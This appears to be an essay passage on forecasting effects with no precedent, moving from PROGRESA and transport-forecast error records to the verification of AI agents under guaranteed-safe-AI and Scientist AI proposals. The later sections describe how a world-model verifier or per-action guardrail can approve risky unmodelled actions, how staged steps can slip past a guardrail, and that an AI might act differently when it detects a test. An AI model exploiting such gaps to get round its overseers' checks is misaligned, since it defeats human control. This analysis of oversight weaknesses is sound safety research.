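Economists have also tested a forecast of this kind against a randomised experiment. In the late 1990s the Mexican government introduced PROGRESA, which paid mothers in poor rural families if their children attended school. The government randomly chose 320 villages to receive the grants first, while another 186 waited. In a 2006 paper, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model of how parents decide about schooling and having children, without using data from families who were receiving the grants. They then used the model to predict the grants' effects and compared its predictions with the experiment's results.

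No family in their data had ever been paid for sending a child to school, but many had given up a child's wages to do so. In later work, Todd and Wolpin explained how this makes a forecast possible. Let y be the family's other income, w what the child could earn and g the grant. The family has y + w if the child works and y + g if the child goes to school. Suppose a second family gets no grant, but has other income of y + g and a child who could earn w − g. It has (y + g) + (w − g) = y + w if the child works and y + g if the child goes to school, so it faces the same choice as the first family.

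For example, suppose a family has 100 pesos a week, the child could earn 30, and the grant for attending school is 20. The family can have 130 pesos with the child at work or 120 with the child at school. A family with 120 pesos and a child who could earn 10 has the same two options without any grant. If 80 per cent of such families send their children to school, the forecast is an 80 per cent chance that the first family will do so with the grant.

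Here too, a change in existing variables can stand in for a new mechanism, just as a change in characteristics can stand in for a new link in a network. The forecast assumes that parents treat a peso from the government like any other peso, and that children's wages do not rise when fewer of them look for work.

Todd and Wolpin found that the model's predictions roughly matched the effects the experiment measured. They then used the model to compare grants the government had not tried. Most children already attended the lower grades, so grants for those grades changed little. The model implied that moving the money to higher grades would increase schooling more at a similar cost, which the experiment alone could not have shown.

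This is good evidence that the method can work. But the conditions were favourable, because the grant altered a trade-off between money and schooling that families already faced. Todd and Wolpin also published their model after the experiment's results were public, so the results may have influenced how they built it, even though the data did not enter the estimates.

### The record of transport forecasts

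Judging how reliable forecasts usually are takes many cases, not just a few famous ones. Transport has the best records, because planners publish a forecast before construction and someone counts the passengers or vehicles afterwards.

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared traffic in the first year with the forecast available when the authorities decided to build. Their sample was 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998. Forecasts for rail were 106 per cent too high on average, so planners expected 206 passengers for every 100 who came. The average overestimate falls to 65 per cent if it includes two German lines that the researchers treated as statistical outliers.

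Don Pickrell, an economist at the US Department of Transportation, had earlier examined ten American projects in his report *Urban rail transit projects*. *U.S. New Urban Rail System Performance*, a page on the advocacy site The Public Purpose, lists his ridership figures for nine of them. Ridership fell short of forecasts by between 28 per cent in Washington and 85 per cent on Miami's metro. *Scaling the Summit* (Voulgaris, 2019) compares Pickrell's results with those for 15 American rail projects that opened between 2008 and 2011. *Forecasting inaccuracies* (Næss, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) reports a study by Morten Skou Nicolaisen of 179 projects in Scandinavia and Britain. The largest comparison for roads, *The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts* (Jawad Hoque, Gregory Erhardt and colleagues, 2022), covers 1,291 projects in the United States and Europe.

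| Projects | Study | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 rail projects, several continents | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 51% fewer passengers than forecast |
| 9 American rail projects, 1970s and 1980s | Pickrell | 65% fewer passengers than forecast |
| 31 rail projects, Scandinavia and Britain | Nicolaisen | Forecasts 20% too high |
| 15 American rail projects, 2008–2011 | Voulgaris | Forecasts too high, with an average error of 48% |
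| 183 road projects, several continents | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 9.5% more traffic than forecast |
| 148 road projects, Scandinavia and Britain | Nicolaisen | Forecasts 11% too low |
| 1,291 road projects, United States and Europe | Hoque and colleagues | 6% less traffic than forecast |

Average errors for road forecasts are small because large overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Half of the road forecasts that Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined were wrong by more than 20 per cent. Hoque and colleagues found a typical error of 17 per cent, with more recent forecasts being more accurate. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) cites an estimate that 20-year forecasts for major roads are likely to be wrong by at least 30 per cent in either direction.

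First-year ridership may understate a railway's eventual use, since people take time to change their habits. Thirty years after BART opened, it was carrying about 313,000 one-way trips each weekday, according to an editor's note in ACCESS Magazine, although by then the district had 34 per cent more people and BART had more lines. Pickrell tried to avoid the problem by measuring ridership as many years after opening as the original forecast had assumed, and he still found large shortfalls.

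Novelty was not the main cause of these errors. Most of the projects were ordinary roads and railways in new places, so planners could learn from similar ones elsewhere. In 1995, when BART had been running for more than 20 years, planners predicted that a new station at Millbrae, south of San Francisco, would attract 16,500 riders each weekday. Dawid (2017), in *Why was BART's Ridership Forecast for Millbrae Station So Wildly Off-Base?*, reports that it had 7,000 riders 14 years after it opened, 58 per cent below the forecast. This error was larger than the logit model's error for the original system.

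### Honest errors and biased incentives

A forecast can be wrong because the model is wrong or because someone wanted a particular answer. In *Playing the Rail Transit Forecasting Game*, the economist Charles Lave argued that bias is a more serious problem than inaccuracy, since honest forecasts should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low.

The errors in road traffic forecasts look roughly like honest mistakes. In the study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, traffic was more than 20 per cent above the forecast on 28 per cent of the roads and more than 20 per cent below it on 21 per cent. By contrast, when the two outliers are left out, traffic was more than 20 per cent below the forecast on 84 per cent of the rail projects and more than 20 per cent above it on none.

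In *A Desire Named Streetcar* (1992), Pickrell checked whether planners in eight cities had put the wrong numbers into their rail ridership models. Some had, as in Miami, which ran only about 40 per cent of the feeder buses that planners had assumed would bring passengers to its stations. But wrong inputs explained less than half of the gap between predicted and actual ridership in every city except Buffalo. The rest had to come from the models themselves, or from how people used them and reported the results.

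He also found that local officials had little reason to want accurate forecasts. A project had to look more cost-effective than its rivals to qualify for federal money, so a high forecast could win a grant, and the structure of the grants did little to discourage exaggeration. The transit industry reacted angrily to his earlier report. In *Let's Make Forecast and Actual Comparisons Fair*, Simon quotes the industry's trade association questioning the motives behind the report, and argues that the report's comparisons were unfair.

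One-sided errors do not prove that anyone lied, because honest forecasters can share a false assumption. After the oil crises of the 1970s, traffic in Denmark fell for the first time in decades. Danish forecasters adjusted their models as if the change were permanent, so they underestimated traffic on new roads when driving boomed in the 1980s. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the average error grew from 3 to 55 per cent in about a decade.

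Uneven checking can also bias forecasts, even when every mistake is honest. One of the 13 transit professionals Voulgaris interviewed explained that people tend to look for mistakes only when a forecast is disappointing. Suppose the correct forecast for a line is 10,000 passengers a day, and mistakes are equally likely to make it 6,000 or 14,000. If planners correct every low forecast but accept every high one, the average forecast will be 12,000.

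Selection has a similar effect. The economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out in 2013 that if governments build the projects with the best forecasts, they will tend to build the ones that forecasters overestimated. The forecasts for completed projects would then be too high on average, even if forecasts were unbiased across all proposals. This could explain part of the shortfall for rail. But forecasts for completed roads were not too high, and selection can explain this only if governments pay less attention to forecasts when choosing roads.

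Næss and colleagues surveyed 92 Scandinavian experts who built transport models or produced forecasts. 53 per cent agreed at least partly that the impossibility of precise prediction was a main cause of forecasting errors. Only 22 per cent said the same of excessive optimism, and slightly more blamed clients for insisting on unrealistic assumptions. These answers are weak evidence about the causes, since few people like to describe their own work as biased. Better records would help. The Federal Transit Administration, which funds American projects, has said that poor documentation limits its ability to determine why past forecasts were wrong.

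The strongest evidence that ordinary modelling mistakes matter comes from a side effect of Summit, a program the agency introduced in 2003 to calculate a new measure of the benefits of transit projects. Summit also produced detailed reports on each ridership forecast, which exposed errors that had been almost impossible to find. Voulgaris's interviewees credit it with making forecasts more rigorous. Four of the 15 projects that opened between 2008 and 2011 attracted more passengers than predicted, whereas none of the projects Pickrell studied had. The improvement does not show that the earlier errors were innocent, because making a model easier to inspect also makes it harder to manipulate.

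Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend reference class forecasting, which corrects forecasting errors whatever their cause. Planners adjust a forecast using the results of similar past projects. If they expect 10,000 passengers a day on a new railway, and earlier railways attracted 49 per cent of their forecasts on average, the adjusted forecast is 4,900. This method requires a record of similar projects, and for something unprecedented the forecaster has to decide what counts as similar. Before BART opened, planners could have classed it with older urban railways, new consumer products or very large public works, and they could not have used BART's own data to determine which comparison was best.

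## Verifying an AI agent that can build what its world model lacks

Some AI safety proposals depend on forecasts of this kind. They would allow an AI agent to act only if a world model, which predicts the consequences of the agent's actions, estimates the probability of harm to be below a set limit. If the agent can write software, install equipment or set up organisations, the world model may have to predict the effects of things that have never existed.

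### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals and gave it a general definition. Besides the AI, a guaranteed safe system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

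They argue that testing cannot give the same assurance, because testers can miss serious failures and an AI might behave differently when it detects a test. They cite bridge-building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

Formally, the world model is a function m(s, a) that takes a state s from a set S and an action a from a set A, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI will observe. It can return several distributions because the modeller may have no good way to assign probabilities to some things, such as how a particular person will behave. The verifier has to check the AI's whole policy, the rule by which the AI chooses each action from its past observations and actions, against all of these distributions.

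The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through a £59 million programme, described on its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI systems for the task because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities.

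Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million has moved to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where the system to verify is often itself software. World models of wider scope are still a research goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them among its priorities but notes that they remain hard to build.

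### What the guarantee covers

A proof about a world model applies to the real world only if every action the agent can take has an interpretation in the model, and the distributions the model gives for each action include what really happens.

An action that builds something can fail either condition. It may match nothing in A or lead to a state outside S, in which case the verifier cannot calculate a probability of harm. It may also match an action in A whose modelled effects omit the new dependence. This second failure is more dangerous because the verifier still calculates a probability, which may be far too low.

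Dalrymple and colleagues' definition rules out both failures by requiring the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. That makes the definition sound, but it includes no method for meeting the requirement for a device nobody has designed yet.

Suppose a chemical tank has two safety barriers, a valve that shuts off the inflow and a pump that drains any excess. The tank leaks only if both fail. Each has its own control unit, which fails 1 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent. The probability that both barriers fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this calculation for redundant components, provided that someone has shown the failures to be independent. The specification allows a joint failure rate of up to 0.1 per cent, so the tank easily meets it.

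An agent assigned to reduce maintenance then replaces the two control units with one shared controller. The controller is as reliable as either old unit, but when it fails, both barriers fail.

| | Separate control units | Shared controller |
|---|---|---|
| Both barriers work | 98.01% | 99% |
| Only the valve fails | 0.99% | 0% |
| Only the pump fails | 0.99% | 0% |
| Both barriers fail | 0.01% | 1% |

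The risk of a leak is now a hundred times higher than before and ten times the permitted limit, yet each barrier still fails 1 per cent of the time. The maintenance records even look better, because the chance that at least one barrier is out of order falls from 1.99 to 1 per cent.

If the world model treats the installation as swapping each control unit for an equally reliable one, the verifier will calculate a joint failure risk of 0.01 per cent and approve the installation. Adjusting the two failure rates in the model cannot correct this, because independent barriers would each have to fail 10 per cent of the time to fail together 1 per cent of the time, and these barriers do not fail that often.

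### Allowing for the worst case

One remedy is not to assume independence. Two events that each have a probability of 1 per cent cannot happen together more than 1 per cent of the time, however they are related. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) developed a verifier that calculates this kind of limit on the probability that an agent will violate a security policy. The limit holds whatever the correlations between uncertain components, such as detectors of personal information. On standard tests of agents that use software tools, the verifier gave a better trade-off between security and usefulness than earlier methods.

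For the tank, the worst-case limit is 1 per cent both before and after the agent installs the controller, so linking the barriers cannot make the limit wrong. But the original tank would also fail the specification, even though its true risk is only a tenth of the risk allowed. Its owner would have to cut one barrier's failure rate by a factor of ten to pass verification. The limit also depends on the barriers' individual failure rates. If the new controller failed 3 per cent of the time, the risk of a leak would be 3 per cent.

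Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest allowing for errors in the world model as a whole. If the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 per cent and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only about 37 per cent. It is also hard to estimate ε for an unprecedented device, and Halpern and colleagues face the same difficulty with the chance of a surprise.

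Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the possible objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The first is that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that sufficiently accurate world models must then be possible. This is plausible, but the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous AI, where the verifier cannot use it. The second, stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, an inspector who reads "the two failures are independent" in the tank's model knows to check that assumption before approving a new controller.

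### The Scientist AI predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a world model that does not need a fixed list of devices. Its variables are true-or-false statements in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. The predictor, Q, estimates the probability that a statement is true given other statements. Q is trained to match the Bayesian posterior obtained by conditioning a prior over causal models, written as programs, on a fixed set of data.

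The training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "disinterested" and argue that it would have no reason to steer the world towards particular outcomes. Other software can use it as a guardrail, blocking any action that the predictor estimates would raise the odds of a specified harm too much compared with doing nothing.

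This approach solves part of the problem with new devices. The predictor can consider the statement "The tank has a shared controller" even if no tank has ever had one, but it still has to estimate what would happen if the statement were true.

Bengio and colleagues treat the publication of a prediction as an intervention, which may change the outcome it concerns. They therefore ask that a published prediction q satisfy a consistency constraint:

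q = Q(y | x, do(published prediction = q))

The predictor should still give y the probability q after accounting for the effects of publishing q. This is the same idea as a stable point in performative prediction.

If several values satisfy the constraint, the surrounding software chooses between them by explicit, audited criteria, such as which value is predicted to lead to the least harm. If none does, it can choose a value that comes close. In the outbreak example, where policymakers impose distancing only if the forecast is above one half, the closest value is exactly one half, but publishing it would make an outbreak certain. A forecast slightly above one half is almost as close and would prevent the outbreak, so the choice of criteria can matter far more than the remaining inconsistency.

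### Whether every future mechanism has a past counterpart

The predictor can learn about the future from past data only if the past and the future have something in common. Bengio and colleagues therefore require every future variable y to have the same mechanism as some past variable y′, so that f_y = f_y′ (Requirement 3.32). Their reason is that causal laws do not change with time, although new data may change our beliefs about them.

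This is very plausible at the level of physics, although predicting what a new device will do requires its design and a great deal of computation as well as the physical laws. Dalrymple and colleagues add that even with a perfect model of physics, one would need further facts about human cells to tell whether a molecule is toxic to people.

The requirement is much less plausible for institutions. After the European Union opened its carbon market, one firm's emissions could depend on another firm's technology through the price of allowances. No variable describing those firms in 2004, before the market opened, had that mechanism. A modeller could look for a counterpart in an older permit market or an ordinary commodity market, and some features would carry over, such as firms generally buying less of something when its price rises. But an *identical* mechanism would need the same rules, enforcement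 and opportunities for fraud.

There is a way to satisfy the requirement for any institution or device, which is to include a switch variable P in the mechanism. For the tank, let r be the unknown risk of a leak with the shared controller. The risk at any time is then

(1 − P) × 0.01% + P × r

This equation holds before and after the installation, so past and future share a mechanism. But as with the farmer's irrigation channel, the past data contain no information about r. Bengio and colleagues say the requirement makes future predictions reuse mechanisms that past data have already constrained. However, past data constrain only the parts of a mechanism that have already operated, and the part that depends on r had not operated before the installation.

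A well-calibrated predictor would at least be uncertain about r, which may be enough for the guardrail to work. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action that would double the odds of a leak. Let c be the predictor's probability that the new controller makes the barriers fail together. The predicted risk is (1 − c) × 0.01% + c × 1%, which reaches 0.02% when c is only about 1%. The guardrail would therefore block the action if the predictor gave joint failure a probability of about 1% or more, even if it could not predict what the controller would do.

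Engineers have long written about components that fail for a shared reason, so a predictor trained on their work would probably put c well above 1 per cent. It might not do so for a danger that nobody has described, such as a new kind of fraud in a new kind of market.

### What the safety theorem leaves out

Bengio and colleagues prove a theorem about a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way, as if it were pursuing a goal. They group predictors by their score on the training objective. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest proportion of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that proportion.

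To illustrate why R should be tiny, they imagine a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors would make any given error and the errors were independent, the proportion making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and the theorem does not assume independence. This matters because a mechanism missing from the data could cause all 10,000 errors at once, just as the shared controller disables both barriers.

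Such a predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem, which measures danger by the probabilities in the Bayesian posterior. If the data contain no trace of a mechanism, the posterior, like the predictor, may underestimate the harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They exclude harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, and they leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. They also exclude deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, agents built on top of the predictor and interactions between several predictors. An agent that builds something unprecedented falls under at least two of these exclusions.

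The guardrail judges one action at a time, so an agent that builds in stages could also accumulate a large risk without being blocked. If the guardrail blocks only actions that at least double the odds of a leak, seven steps could each multiply the odds by 1.93 and pass, although together they would multiply them by about 100. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the total risk stays acceptable. For a project of limited length, they suggest setting a fixed limit on the total risk from all the agent's steps.

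### Four responses and their costs

The most cautious response is to allow only actions whose interpretation people have settled in advance. The agent might be allowed to open the valve and run the pump but not install equipment. This follows the spirit of D4, under which an action that produces a dependence the graph rules out does not count as an intervention. The restriction suits narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

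Under this restriction, the agent cannot build anything new, even though that may be what its owner wanted it for. The agent can also easily get around the restriction by accident. Suppose it operates both the valve and the pump, and goes offline 1 per cent of the time. Each of its actions only sets a permitted value, but the agent itself has become the shared controller. A verifier that checks the whole policy could catch this if the world model includes the possibility that the agent goes offline.

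Other people's behavior may also come to depend on the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them. A record of a million safe miles would then no longer show that the cars were safe, even if the cars had not changed.

Alternatively, the agent could propose any action but abstain when the model has no interpretation for it. Abstaining too often makes an agent useless. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) points out that a method can reduce both harmful actions and the effort spent on checking to zero by declining everything, so its tests also measure how many of the safe actions the agent carries out.

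Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If the tank's old control units wore out until each failed 15 per cent of the time, both barriers would fail together 2.25 per cent of the time, which is worse than with the shared controller. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a prediction is the cautious choice and say that other cases need separate analysis. Abstention also depends on detecting that the interpretation is missing, so it offers no protection when the model has one that omits the new dependence.

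Extending the model before anyone builds the device avoids both problems if the extension is right. The agent would have to submit the controller's design, and an engineer would add a variable for whether the controller works, with an arrow to each barrier. The verifier would then calculate the joint risk of 1 per cent and reject the installation. The agent could propose a better design, such as a shared controller with an independent backup for the pump.

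Extending and checking the model may take far longer than building the device. Ammann cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Much of the ARIA programme aims to make verification keep pace by having AI agents write the models and proofs while people review the assumptions. This is most promising for software and machines, whose designs can be written down in full, and less so for new institutions, because their designs don't specify how people will respond to them.

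The remaining response is to let the agent build, then watch for dependences that the model rules out. Both Ammann and Dalrymple et al. recommend checking observations against the world model while the system runs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and proposes agents that keep refining a verifiable model as they interact with their surroundings.

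Monitoring can catch mistakes that nobody anticipated, but only after the new mechanism has begun to operate, and sometimes long after. Suppose the tank's owner tests both barriers together every week. With the shared controller, the owner would need 299 tests, or nearly six years, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing them fail together at least once. Testing the valve and the pump on different days might never reveal the problem, because each would continue to fail 1 per cent of the time. If both barriers failed in a real emergency before they failed together in a test, the owner would first learn of the new dependence from a leak.

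Someone must also be able to act on the warning. Dalrymple and colleagues note that shutting down a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be unsafe, so they recommend a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. For the tank, this could mean keeping the old control units connected until engineers have confirmed that the new one works. Monitoring is therefore most useful for changes that are easy to undo. An engineer can disconnect a controller in an afternoon, but once firms have invested on the basis of a new market's prices, closing the market does not undo those investments.
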